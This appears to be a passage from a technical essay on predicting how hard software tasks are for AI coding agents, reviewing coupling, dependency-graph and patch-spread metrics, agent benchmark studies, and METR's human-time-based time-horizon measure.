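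They also showed that dividing a metric by the number of lines, a common shortcut, does not remove the influence of size. For example, a method without branches has a cyclomatic complexity of 1, or 0.5 per line if it has two lines and 0.02 if it has fifty. The shortcut therefore turns a positive correlation with size into a negative one.

*Assessing the Construct Validity of Object-Oriented, Class-Level Code Quality Metrics* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.31 between a class's size and its out-coupling, which is its reliance on other classes. If coupling correlated with faults at 0.5 and size did at 0.6, as in the earlier example, the partial correlation between coupling and faults, controlling for size, would be 0.41. Coupling therefore seems to be distinct from size, and a better candidate to add to a line count than metrics that correlate with size at nearly 0.9. But the same paper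 warns that many widely cited metrics do not appear to measure what their names suggest.

### Coupling and coding agents

Coupling may not predict agents' pass rates, even if it predicts faults. A class with many connections could accumulate faults because programmers edit it often, even if each edit is easy. Agents can also handle some coupling with little effort, since one search command lists every file that mentions a class.

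*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) tested a related property by giving agents 33 tasks in cleaner and messier versions of the same code. On the cleaner versions, agents returned to files they had already visited 34% less often and produced 8.5% less output, but their pass rate was 0.9 percentage points lower. The difference in pass rate ranged from −6.5 to +5.0 points across the six repositories, and with so few tasks the overall difference is indistinguishable from zero. Cleanliness includes much besides coupling, but coupling might similarly make agents do more work without making them fail more often.

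To isolate the effect of coupling, researchers could pair tasks from the same repository, which would hold repository size and programming language constant. The reference patches in each pair would change similar numbers of lines in classes of similar length, but one would change a class with high fan-in and fan-out and the other a class with few connections. After removing any tasks with faulty tests, the researchers would have the same agents attempt both tasks several times.

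The comparison would need about 190 matched pairs of tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in pass rate, assuming that pass rates have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across tasks and that matching does little to reduce it. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, and many would have no suitable match.

Patch size may also mediate the effect of coupling. If a method has thirty callers and a task changes its parameters, the agent has to edit all thirty calls, so coupling makes the patch longer. Matching on patch size would remove this part of the effect. Researchers should report the difference in pass rates without matching, to show whether coupling predicts failure, and with matching, to show whether it still does so among patches of similar length.

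Giving agents the same task in two versions of a repository that differ in coupling but not in length would provide stronger causal evidence. A rewritten version might be harder only because the original was in the model's training data, so the experiment would also need a rewrite that leaves coupling unchanged.

Even if coupling predicted failure, it would be awkward to use in a capability threshold. As with cyclomatic complexity, an evaluator has to know which code the change will touch before computing coupling. The score also depends on how programmers divide the code. Merging `Invoice` and `Customer` into one class would lower the total CBO of the shop's classes from 10 to 6, although the program would do the same things and the merged class would be longer than either original.

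## Dependency structure of the codebase

Coupling counts a class's immediate neighbours, but changing a function can also cause problems several steps away, in code that depends on it indirectly. A dependency graph, a map of which files or modules rely on which others, includes these indirect links. Researchers use it to describe a module by its position in the graph, and a whole codebase by how far changes could spread.

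### Extracting and reading the graph

An analysis tool reads the source files and finds every place where one file refers to another, such as an import, a function call or an inherited class. It then draws an arrow from the referring file to the file that contains the definition. Working out which definition a name refers to is the hard step. A Java compiler resolves most names, so Premraj and Herzig (2011) took their graphs from compiled code in *Network versus Code Metrics to Predict Defects*. In Python, `order.cancel()` may call any of several functions depending on what `order` holds when the program runs, so a tool has to guess or leave the arrow out.

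Suppose a program has four modules in a chain, where A uses B, B uses C and C uses D. Its depth, the length of the longest path, is three steps. It has no cycles, which are paths that lead back to where they started. Centrality measures how important a module's position is, and it has many versions. One of them, betweenness, counts the shortest paths that pass through a module. B and C each score 2, while A and D score 0, even though a mistake in D could affect every other module.

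Propagation cost, a measure from *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2005), is the share of all ordered pairs of modules in the graph in which the first can reach the second by following arrows. Each module counts as reaching itself. In this table, 1 means that the row's module can reach the column's.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
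| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ten of the 16 pairs are reachable, so the propagation cost is 62.5%. If a programmer now adds one line to D that calls a function in A, the chain becomes a cycle, every module can reach every other, and the propagation cost rises to 100%. Propagation cost can therefore reflect a structural change that barely affects the line count, although that change may not make any task harder.

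A weakness of propagation cost is that it falls when a repository gains unrelated code. Adding a second, unlinked chain of four modules makes 20 of the 64 pairs reachable and lowers the propagation cost to 31%, but a task inside either chain is as hard as before. *Decoupling Level* (Mo, Cai and colleagues, 2016) examined 108 open-source projects and found propagation cost below 20% in 70% of those with more than 1,000 files, but in only about 48% of the smaller ones. An evaluator who ranked repositories by propagation cost would partly be ranking them by size, and large ones would tend to be rated easier.

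### Position in the graph and defects

Zimmermann and Nagappan (2008), in *Predicting Defects using Network Analysis on Dependency Graphs*, tested whether a binary's position in the dependency graph predicts faults in Windows Server 2003. They computed about 60 network measures for each binary, then trained models on a random two thirds of the binaries and tested them on the rest, over 300 random splits. Models with network measures did about 10% better than models with ordinary code metrics.

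Premraj and Herzig repeated the study on files from three Java projects (JRuby, ArgoUML and Eclipse), using roughly 58 network measures and 8 code metrics, including length. With random splits, the advantage of the network measures was even larger, at 20% to 25%. This advantage disappeared when they trained the models on one release and predicted defects in the next, which is how a company would use them. The network measures also had no consistent advantage when the models predicted defects in a different project.

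A likely reason is that a random split puts files from the same release in both the training data and the test data, and many of these files are neighbours in the graph. Fifty-eight measures can describe a neighbourhood precisely, so a model may learn which parts of that release were faulty without learning anything general about central files. Studies of coding agents face the same risk because SWE-bench Verified covers only 12 projects, and a predictor tested on held-out tasks may already have learned which projects are hard. Testing only on repositories that are absent from the training data avoids this problem.

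*Revisiting the Impact of Dependency Network Metrics on Software Defect Prediction* (Gong, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2022) used a stronger baseline of 54 code metrics. It compared these with dependency network metrics on three prediction tasks in three settings, using 30 versions of nine projects.

| Setting | Number of defects | Defective or not | Ranking that allows for inspection effort |
|---|---|---|---|
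| Within a project | Network measures help | Network measures help | Network measures help |
| Across versions | Code metrics better | About equal | Network measures help |
| Across projects | Code metrics better | About equal | Network measures help |

The middle column is closest to what Premraj and Herzig tested, and there the advantage again disappears outside the original setting. Network measures do better in the last column, although Gong and colleagues warn that some of the gains are marginal.

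### Architecture and maintenance work

MacCormack and colleagues compared the Linux operating system with the Mozilla web browser. The first version of Mozilla was less modular than Linux, but after a deliberate redesign it was more modular than Linux. This is evidence that measures of the dependency graph can detect an intentional restructuring, but not that developers then worked faster or made fewer mistakes.

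Mo and colleagues describe three students' programs for the same assignment, a questionnaire system, whose propagation costs were 25%, 37% and 51%. In the third, one class depended on every type of question and answer, which left only two classes that a programmer could change independently. The assignment cannot explain these differences, since it was the same for all three programs. Mo and colleagues also found that propagation cost sometimes barely changes when an architecture changes drastically. Their alternative, decoupling level, measures how much of a system consists of small modules that programmers can change or replace separately.

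In the largest study of maintenance, *Understanding Architectural Complexity, Maintenance Burden, and Developer Sentiment*, Cai, He and colleagues examined 1,252 Java and C++ projects at Google. For each project, they calculated the share of work that went into new features rather than bug fixes, measured in lines of code, coding time and number of changes. In projects with a higher propagation cost, a smaller share of the lines and coding time went into features. The researchers tested 30 combinations of structural measure and work measure. Five remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, and two of those involved propagation cost. Decoupling level was not significantly related to any work measure.

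These results concern how teams divide their effort, and a project's age could affect both its structure and its need for bug fixes. The counts of cycles and other design faults also correlated with the number of files, at 0.32 to 0.77. Cai and colleagues divided these counts by the number of files or lines, but Chowdhury and colleagues showed for other metrics that division does not remove the influence of size.

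A file's position in a system may matter more than the system's average. DX's *The Cost of Architectural Complexity*, a newsletter summary of earlier research, reports that core files, which are connected to much of the system in both directions, had 3.4 times as many defects as peripheral files. Files with high cyclomatic complexity had 2.1 times as many bug fixes as files with low complexity. Core files may also be longer or busier, so 3.4 is an upper estimate of the effect of position.

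### Links that the graph misses

A graph built from source code contains only the links that the analysis tool can read there. Programs also have links that arise in other ways:

- **At run time.** A Python program may build a function's name from pieces, as in `getattr(handler, "on_" + event)()`. If `event` is "refund", this calls `on_refund`, but the full name appears nowhere except in the function's own definition.
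- **By configuration.** A settings file may list the plug-ins that a program loads when it starts. No source file refers to them, so the graph shows them as isolated modules.
- **By convention.** A web framework may match a page to a template because their file names agree. Renaming either one breaks the page, although neither contains a reference to the other.

Some frameworks distort the graph in the opposite direction. Many Java projects at Google use dependency injection, in which a special class connects the parts of a program. According to Cai and colleagues, these connector classes depend on so many others that they can make a system look like one large module, which may explain the weak results for decoupling level.

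A project's history can reveal some dependencies that the code doesn't show. Two files have a logical dependency if developers tend to change them together, whether or not the code connects them. If developers changed a page 20 times and a template in 15 of those changes, the two are probably linked. *Software Dependencies, Work Dependencies, and Their Impact on Failures* (Cataldo, Mockus and colleagues) compares logical dependencies with syntactic ones, which are visible in the code, and with dependencies between the people doing the work. Its data cover eight years of development by 154 developers at two companies. All three kinds of dependency were associated with more customer-reported faults, and logical dependencies explained the most variation.

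Cataldo and Herbsleb reached a similar conclusion about how quickly teams resolve change requests. Teams were faster when the developers who needed to coordinate did so, and logical dependencies were much more useful than call and data dependencies for identifying those developers.

Leaving out logical dependencies is a serious problem for measures based on source code alone, since these links seem to be the more informative ones. But developers edit faulty files often, so faults can cause shared changes as well as result from them. A study therefore has to take the shared changes from an earlier period than the faults. Logical dependencies also can't be measured in a new project, because it has no history to analyse.

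The graph is a misleading measure of complexity for both invented tasks, much as class coupling is. The settings module in the rename task would be highly central, and the graph might contain no path between the two processes in the race-condition task.

### How agents find the code to change

Tangled dependencies could make tasks harder for agents by hiding the code that needs to change. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, looked for this in 16,758 runs by seven models with three scaffolds. They compared the files and functions changed in the reference patch with those each agent opened and edited, and sorted the failed runs by the stage where the agent went wrong. An agent passed a stage if it covered at least half of the relevant files or functions.

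The table shows results for two of the models with the SWE-agent scaffold. PolyBench Verified has 382 tasks from 20 repositories in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

| Model and benchmark | Did not open the files | Did not see the functions | Edited the wrong functions | Edited the right functions incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | 6.7% | 4.3% | 20.9% | 68.1% |
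| GPT-5, PolyBench Verified | 18.8% | 41.3% | 8.7% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, SWE-bench Verified | 9.1% | 10.7% | 13.4% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, PolyBench Verified | 28.0% | 39.8% | 11.1% | 21.1% |

When capable models fail on SWE-bench Verified, they have usually found the right code. Some of these failures may be correct patches that the tests wrongly reject. Others are partly location errors, because an agent could pass a stage with only half of the functions. Kim and colleagues classified 17.6% of the 914 failures in the last category, across all seven models, as edits to the wrong function within the right file.

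The result also depends on what counts as relevant code. The reference patches change only 1.4 files and 2.1 functions on average. When Kim and colleagues also counted functions one call away from the changed ones, more of the failures moved into the first category. They prefer the narrow definition because it separates the stages more clearly. The wider definition seems at least as relevant for studying dependencies, since an agent can edit the right function and break a caller it never opened.

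On PolyBench, finding code was a much bigger problem than on SWE-bench Verified, and 60% of GPT-5's failures occurred before it had seen the functions it needed to change. The two benchmarks differ in their repositories, languages and tasks, so the comparison does not show that dependencies caused the difference.

Opening more files does not reliably help agents. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found that, for every model, there was usually a point beyond which opening more files was a sign of struggle. Claude 3.5 opened an average of 2.41 files per task, while other models averaged between 1.66 and 1.90. Agents may open many files because the task is hard or because they search badly. Comparing successful and failed runs on the same task can separate these causes, whereas comparing different tasks cannot. The 9,374 runs that Mehtiyev and Assunção collected are suitable for this because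 nearly every agent tried every task.

### Benchmarks with wider dependencies

A benchmark could test the effect of dependencies by varying them while holding other properties fixed. Current benchmarks do this only partly. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) calculates a centrality score for the code that each reference patch touches, to check whether tasks with the same label involve similar changes. However, the score combines dependencies with recent edits and code complexity, so if it correlated with failure, we could not tell which of the three mattered.

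*WideSWE* (2026) uses tasks that require coordinated changes in several repositories, so the dependency graph of any one repository covers only part of the task. It tests seven combinations of model, scaffold and reasoning effort, and its reported success rates for bug fixes and new features include values from 32% to 45%. A task counts as solved only if the tests pass in every repository that needs a change. As with MirrorCode's scoring, this rule alone lowers the success rate on larger tasks. If an agent had an independent 80% chance of success in each repository, it would solve 64% of tasks that span two repositories and 41% of those that span four. The benchmark also records success for each repository separately. If that rate falls as the number of repositories rises, the links between them are probably making the work harder.

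In *Update from Hell* (2026), the agent must upgrade an external package and repair whatever the new version breaks. The program's internal dependency graph can be identical before and after the upgrade, because the breaking change is in the package's code. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 79 tasks with the scaffold OpenCode, 84 with Claude Code and 88 with Copilot CLI. These differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them.

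### The task or the scaffold

The effect of the scaffold is clearer in the data from Kim and colleagues. With SWE-agent, which has dedicated commands for viewing and editing files, Qwen3-Coder-480B missed the relevant functions in 10.7% of its failures on SWE-bench Verified. With a scaffold that offered only a command line, the figure was 40.3%. The tasks and their dependency graphs were the same, but the scaffolds had different limits on run length, so the tools may not explain the whole difference. For GPT-5, the pattern of failures changed much less, which suggests that stronger models can make up for poor tools.

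A tool that shows the agent the dependency graph might therefore help it find the right code, but the failure counts limit how much this could raise the pass rate. Kim and colleagues classified 163 of GPT-5's failures on SWE-bench Verified, and about 18 of them occurred before it had seen the right functions. Even if a perfect search tool turned all 18 into successes, the pass rate would rise by only 3.6 percentage points. On PolyBench, about 125 of 208 failures were of this kind, and turning them all into successes would raise the pass rate by 33 points. The real gains from better search would be smaller, because agents that find the right code often still fail. A graph tool could also prevent some incorrect edits by showing the agent which callers a change would affect, a benefit this calculation leaves out.

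Comparisons between whole scaffolds cannot isolate these effects. An experiment would need to run the same model in the same scaffold, with and without the graph tool, on tasks that differ in how much code depends on the part to be changed. Suppose the agent without the tool passes 80% of tasks with few dependent modules and 60% of tasks with many, and with the tool it passes 81% and 78%. The gap would have shrunk from 20 points to 3, so most of the difficulty predicted by the dependency measure would have come from lacking a good search tool. If the gap stayed near 20 points, that would be much better evidence that the dependencies themselves make the task hard.

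## How widely the required change is spread

The spread of a change is the number of files, directories and hunks that the reference patch spans. A scattered change could be harder because the agent has to find every place and keep the edits consistent, and missing one place can make the tests fail. But a change can also be scattered just because the same simple edit recurs many times.

### Measures of spread

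The simplest measures are the number of files and the number of hunks changed. The rename task changes 30 files and 60 hunks, and the race-condition task changes one of each. The hunk gap is the average number of unchanged lines between consecutive hunks. If a patch edits lines 10 to 12 of a file and then lines 113 to 115, the gap is 100 lines.

A file count gives a file with one changed line the same weight as a file with a hundred. Entropy takes the distribution of the edits into account:

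H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is a file's share of the changed lines, and the sum runs over all the changed files. If the rename task's changed lines are spread evenly over its 30 files, each file has a share of 1/30, and H = log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. The race-condition task has all its changes in one file, so its entropy is 0. Four files with equal shares give 2 bits, but if one of them has 97% of the changed lines and the others have 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. This entropy doesn't measure scatter within a file, so a patch with sixty hunks in one long file also scores 0.

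Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniCode*, a benchmark built from 494 issues in Python, Java and C++ projects, combine several counts into one score:

files + hunks + lines / 10

If additions and deletions count separately, the rename task scores 30 + 60 + 24 = 114 and the race-condition task scores 1 + 1 + 0.6 = 2.6. If each altered line counts once, the scores are 102 and 2.3. Either way, the rename task scores about 44 times as high, although the expert finishes it in an eighteenth of the time.

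Real projects contain changes like the rename task. Pfeiffer's *Automatically Assessing Complexity of Contributions to Git Repositories* describes an update to the copyright notices in Gaffer, a graph database. The update replaced 1,977 lines in 1,975 files, although only four digits had to change. Pfeiffer contrasts it with a redesign of Gaffer's storage engine, which changed hundreds of lines in dozens of files, and argues that the redesign was more complex because its edits had high entropy. By the formula above, however, the copyright update has an entropy of about 10.9 bits, close to the maximum for that many files. If the redesign changed fewer than 44 files, its entropy was less than half of that.

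Pfeiffer's score limits this problem by grouping counts into five levels and averaging them. On its scale of 1 to 5, the copyright update scores 2.5, the rename task about 1.25, and the race-condition task 1. Both invented tasks therefore fall in the lowest level, which is reasonable for the rename but not for the race condition. The score agreed with Pfeiffer's manual ratings on 36 of 48 real changes and never differed from them by more than one level. But Pfeiffer made those ratings after designing the score, and did not compare either with the time the changes took.

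Sonwane and colleagues compared their score with agents' results. The average score of the reference patches rises from 7.1 for Python to 19.2 for Java and 47.6 for C++, while the best success rate on bug fixes falls from 68.9% to 31.2% and 19.6%. They conclude that the score is a "meaningful proxy" for difficulty. But with only three languages, an unrelated measure would produce this order by chance one time in six, and the C++ tasks come from just three projects.

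The comparison within each language is better evidence. For the model DeepSeek-V3.1, the reference patches had an average score of 5.2 for solved tasks and 9.5 for unsolved tasks in Python, 6.5 and 26.5 in Java, and 9.2 and 54.3 in C++. But each attempt had a budget of $2, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often used it up on Java and C++ tasks before producing a patch. The score also includes a line count, which, judging by the published averages, contributes about a third of the Python score and more than half of the C++ score. The results therefore do not show that spread matters apart from length.

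### From risky commits to failed tasks

These measures come from research on defects. In 2009, Hassan proposed predicting faults from the entropy of the changes made to a system's files, on the theory that scattered changes are complex. Other researchers applied similar measures to single commits, the sets of changes that programmers save to a project's history. This work, known as just-in-time defect prediction, aims to estimate whether a commit will introduce a bug as soon as a programmer submits it. *DARE* (Lee, Jung and Nam, 2026) cites a large 2013 study by Kamei and others that linked the size and diffusion of changes to this risk.

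*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) summarises earlier research as showing that diffusion, or how widely a change is spread, distinguishes risky commits from clean ones more consistently than the volume of changes does. That finding may not carry over to agents. A commit is risky if the finished change is likely to contain a mistake that somebody will discover later, whereas an agent still has to work out what to change. A 30-file rename is a risky commit because a programmer can easily overlook a 31st file, but an agent that can search the code and run the tests may catch the omission before it finishes.

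### Al-Haque and Johnson's study

To test the idea on agents, Al-Haque and Johnson used Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026), a public collection of 258,000 agent runs. Every run used the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, in the same scaffold, OpenHands, with at most 100 steps. Al-Haque and Johnson excluded tasks with incompatible patches or missing repositories, leaving 45,769 tasks from 1,553 repositories, with an average of 4.8 runs per task. The tasks came from SWE-rebench, which collects real issues, and SWE-smith, which inserts artificial bugs into working code.

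The study calculated 63 features from the reference patch, the repository and the issue text, using fixed rules that need no language model. It then removed nine that the other features could almost entirely predict, including the total number of changed files, the total number of changed lines and the entropy of the change. The study therefore did not test entropy separately, but it kept closely related measures such as the number of hunks, hunks per file and the number of directories.

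The main model, XGBoost, combines hundreds of small decision trees. Al-Haque and Johnson trained it on 80% of the tasks and tested it on the rest. The outcomes it predicted included the pass rate and whether at least one run succeeded, which was true for 67.5% of the tasks.

| Features used | Number of features | AUC for at least one success | Share of pass-rate variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
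| Patch | 13 | 0.846 | 37.5% |
| Repository | 14 | 0.839 | 35.0% |
| Patch and repository | 27 | 0.861 | 40.1% |
| All, including issue text | 54 | 0.863 | 40.6% |

Every run used the same agent, so differences in ability between agents cannot inflate these AUCs the way they do in studies that pool many agents. Logistic regression, a simpler model, reached only 0.750 with all the features, so the relationship is nonlinear or depends on combinations of features.

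Al-Haque and Johnson then used SHAP values, which divide each prediction into contributions from individual features. Deleted lines, the number of hunks and the hunk gap contributed the most, together making up 29% of the total. Higher values of all three lowered the predicted chance of success. Deleted lines contributed an average of 0.406 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies or divides the odds of success by 1.5. The strongest repository feature, the number of top-level directories, contributed 0.153.

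Two of the three leading features measure spread, and they mattered in a model that also included lines added and deleted. This is some evidence that spread provides information that size does not. SHAP values test this only indirectly, because they show how much each of several related features contributed to one model's predictions. A direct test would remove the hunk features and measure how much the AUC falls.

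### What else the features could reveal

Repository features describe the project rather than the task, so their AUC of 0.839 is surprisingly high. In *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), all of a project's artificial tasks share one environment, built from a single version of the code. The number of files or top-level directories should therefore be nearly the same for all of them. A model that uses only such features can hardly distinguish tasks within a project, so most of its success must come from distinguishing projects.

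The model may do this by identifying projects from its training data, a risk that random splits also carry in defect prediction. Al-Haque and Johnson divided the data by task, so tasks from the same repository appear in both the training and test data. SWE-smith contributes about 80% of the tasks, and Together AI lists 37,221 of them from 124 repositories, or about 300 each. Roughly 240 tasks from a typical project would be in the training data and 60 in the test data. The model could learn the project's success rate from the training tasks and predict the same rate for the test tasks.

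This problem is inferred from the published design and has not been demonstrated. Al-Haque and Johnson report no test on unseen repositories and do not discuss the issue among the study's limitations. Their ten-fold cross-validation gave similar results, but they do not describe keeping each repository's data in one fold there either. Predicted success fell as each of the leading repository features rose, which counts against the suspicion because a model that only recognized repositories would not necessarily show such a consistent pattern. Repository scale probably has some real effect, but the AUC of 0.839 is not a reliable estimate of it.

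The mixture of real and artificial tasks raises a similar concern, since a feature might predict success by revealing a task's source. Together AI made 8 attempts at each SWE-rebench task and 4 at each SWE-smith task. An agent with a 20% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once 83% of the time in 8 attempts, but only 59% of the time in 4. In the actual data, at least one attempt succeeded on 73.9% of SWE-rebench tasks and 64.9% of SWE-smith tasks. Predicting success from the source alone would therefore give an AUC of about 0.53, so the source cannot explain much of the result.

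Differences among the artificial tasks may be more serious. Yang and colleagues created bugs in several ways, and the size and shape of a patch can show which method they used. A language model asked to introduce a bug into a function changed a median of 3 lines, while one asked to rewrite a function from its description changed a median of 24. About a fifth of the tasks in the original SWE-smith collection combine several bugs from the same file or module.

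For combined bugs, more hunks often means more separate problems for the agent to solve, and missing any one of them fails the task. Spread of this kind would cause failures, but it differs from the spread in the rename task, where all 60 hunks follow from one decision. An estimate of spread's effect based largely on combined bugs could greatly overstate the difficulty of a scattered but repetitive change.

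The meaning of "deleted lines" is also unclear for the artificial tasks. SWE-smith stores a patch that inserts the bug, so the solution is that patch in reverse. If the bug-inserting patch deletes ten lines, the agent has to write ten lines. Al-Haque and Johnson do not say whether they reversed these patches before counting. If they did not, their strongest predictor mostly measures code that the agent must write, though for the real issues from SWE-rebench it measures code that the agent must delete.

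The distribution of outcomes also makes the prediction easier. The agent solved 49.8% of the tasks in every run, 32.5% in none, and only 17.7% in some, so the AUC mostly reflects how well the model separates tasks the agent always solves from tasks it never solves. Some of the unsolved tasks may have faulty tests or environments. If such faults were concentrated in certain projects, repository features would predict these failures well without measuring difficulty.

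Al-Haque and Johnson caution that the importance of repository scale may reflect how this particular agent searches for code, and that the repositories are mostly Python projects the model may have seen in training. They also acknowledge that a task with a simple reference patch can still require complex reasoning, which is true of the race-condition task. They recommend repeating the analysis with other agents.

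### Results with other agents

The study by Lee and colleagues is the closest to a replication. They measured each task's difficulty by its failure rate among 20 to 125 agents, for 2,594 tasks. They divided the tasks into four sets, trained a model on three at a time and predicted difficulty in the fourth. They also kept tasks from the same repository together when tuning the model. Of the model's 151 features, 46 describe the reference patch, including its size, its distribution over files and the number of functions it changes.

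The predicted and observed order of tasks correlated at 0.48 to 0.62 across the four sets. The correlation was weakest for SWE-bench-Live Lite, which includes projects absent from the other three. Those three all come from the same 12 repositories, so a model tested on one of them had already been given tasks from the same projects.

The contribution of the patch features correlated with difficulty at 0.41, the highest of the seven feature groups. This supports Al-Haque and Johnson's main finding, although the group mixes spread with size and structure. For the repository's structure and history, the correlation was only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Such a weak result would be expected if recognising projects had inflated the earlier AUC of 0.839. The contrast is not conclusive, because Lee and colleagues used different repository features and had far fewer repositories to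 compare.

They also found that different groups of agents largely agree about which tasks are hard. On SWE-bench Verified, the difficulty rankings from earlier and later agents correlated at 0.92, and those from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at 0.81. This makes using a single agent less worrying, though two individual agents would agree less closely than these group averages do.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues comes closer to testing whether spread causes failures. For tasks whose predicted difficulty came mainly from the patch features, they gave an agent a tool that lists other places a change may affect, such as the callers of an altered function. The agent's success rate rose by 21 percentage points. But the experiment included only three such tasks, and one of them accounted for 11 of the 16 additional successes. The tool also reran relevant tests and reported errors, which could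 help with almost any task.

Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Beyond Accuracy*, studied spread more directly. They ran four agents on 404 bugs whose fixes each had at least two hunks, and 372 of the bugs were in Java. The table shows the share of bugs each agent fixed.

| Location of the hunks | Bugs | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
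| Same method or class | 65 | 100% | 92% | 49% | 25% |
| Same file | 201 | 93% | 85% | 50% | 32% |
| Neighbouring files | 72 | 88% | 90% | 26% | 19% |
| Distant files | 51 | 92% | 92% | 35% | 24% |
| Scattered across the repository | 15 | 87% | 73% | 33% | 13% |

Nashid and colleagues conclude that spread strongly influences success, but the effect differed between agents. Codex did better on fixes in distant files than on fixes within one file, and Claude Code did about equally well on both. Only the two weaker agents did clearly worse when a fix involved several files. The last row covers 15 bugs, so Codex's 73% represents 11 successes. All the agents had failing tests to run, which could alert them to a place they had missed.

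For the hardest bugs, the project mattered more than the number of files that had to change. Of the 12 bugs that no agent fixed, 8 came from JacksonDatabind, a Java library that supplied only 10% of all the bugs. Seven of the 12 needed changes in only one file.

Hunk divergence, another measure in the same study, could handle the rename task better than the others. It is the average dissimilarity between pairs of hunks multiplied by ln n, where n is the number of hunks. Dissimilarity depends on the text and structure of the edits and on whether they are in different files, so sixty copies of one edit score lower than sixty unrelated edits in the same places. For every agent, the bugs it failed to fix had a higher median divergence than the bugs it fixed, but the difference was modest for the two strongest agents, Claude Code (0.47 against 0.40) and Codex (0.47 against 0.39). Nashid and colleagues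 call divergence a strong predictor, but they do not report how well it predicts success on unseen bugs.

*BC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports a larger effect. With GitHub Copilot as the scaffold, the success rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 fell by more than 20 percentage points when a task required changes in more than one file, and by more than 25 points when the patch exceeded ten lines. Patches that touch several files also tend to be longer, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

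### Spread before a solution exists

Evaluators measure spread, like patch size, from a solution that the agent has not seen. Al-Haque and Johnson present their method as a way to estimate difficulty before running any agent, which is possible for a benchmark that already has reference patches. Because measuring spread requires a solution, Lee and colleagues limit their claim to building and evaluating benchmarks. For new work, an evaluator would have to predict the spread from the issue text and the repository.

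The spread of some changes is easy to predict. In the rename task, a text search for the option's name would find most or all of the 30 files within seconds. In the race-condition task, nobody can tell how many files need changing until they have found the cause. Spread is therefore easiest to predict for mechanical changes, where it is a poor guide to difficulty.

Even a known reference patch gives the spread of only one possible solution. A developer could carry out the rename by editing 30 files, or could make the program accept the new name as an alias in one file, which would lower the entropy from 4.9 bits to 0. If users only need the new name to work, both solutions satisfy the request, so the same request can have either score.

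## Human completion time

The code measures described so far either score the rename task as harder than the race-condition task or do not distinguish between them. Human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to complete a task, ranks the race-condition task as harder, at 6 hours compared with 20 minutes for the rename. Human time is also the basis of METR's time horizon, the best-known scale of AI ability. An AI's time horizon is the human time of tasks that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

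### From timed experts to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon. The version of this measure that METR used for most of 2026 is based on 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, 2026) counts 66 very short computer operations, 157 longer tasks, mostly in software engineering, and 5 AI research problems. For each task, people and AIs have the same written instructions and the same place to enter the answer, and the same program scores it.

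*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR calculates the human completion time for a task. METR usually times about four engineers on each task, leaves out the failed attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer succeeds in 2 hours and another in 8, the human time is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, whereas the ordinary mean would be 5. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timing, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

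Each AI then attempts each task several times, typically eight. METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

log-odds of success = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the human time in minutes, p is the probability of success, and the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). Each AI has its own α and β, and every doubling of human time lowers the log-odds by β. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families, so that ten near-copies of one task do not count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

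Suppose an AI has α = 6 and β = 1. Its log-odds of success are zero when log₂ t = 6, so its 50% horizon is 2⁶ = 64 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of 1.39. This happens when log₂ t = 4.61, so the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes. This AI would complete the rename task 84% of the time and the race-condition task 8% of the time.

A second AI with α = 3 and β = 0.5 also has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes, but its 80% horizon is only 9 minutes. It would do worse than the first AI on the rename task and better on the race-condition task, where it would succeed 22% of the time. A single horizon is therefore not enough to determine which of two AIs is better at a task of a given length.

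Kwa (2026) explains in a METR note on the limitations of time horizon that a four-hour time horizon does not mean the AI can work alone for four hours, since it usually finishes much faster than a person would. A four-hour horizon also does not mean that people can hand over every shorter task, because some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

### The November 2026 results

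By early 2026, the best models had nearly saturated the task set. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks that most influenced the calculation took contractors 8 hours or less, and none was longer than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is wide because there are few long tasks and their human completion times are more often guesses.

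A few tasks could change such an estimate a lot. When Barry excluded METR's published tasks, the Opus 4.6 horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of the 5 AI research problems. It is more likely that these five tasks had too much weight in the estimate than that Opus 4.6 had been trained on them, because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the published tasks, and Opus 4.6 is generally strong at this kind of optimisation problem.

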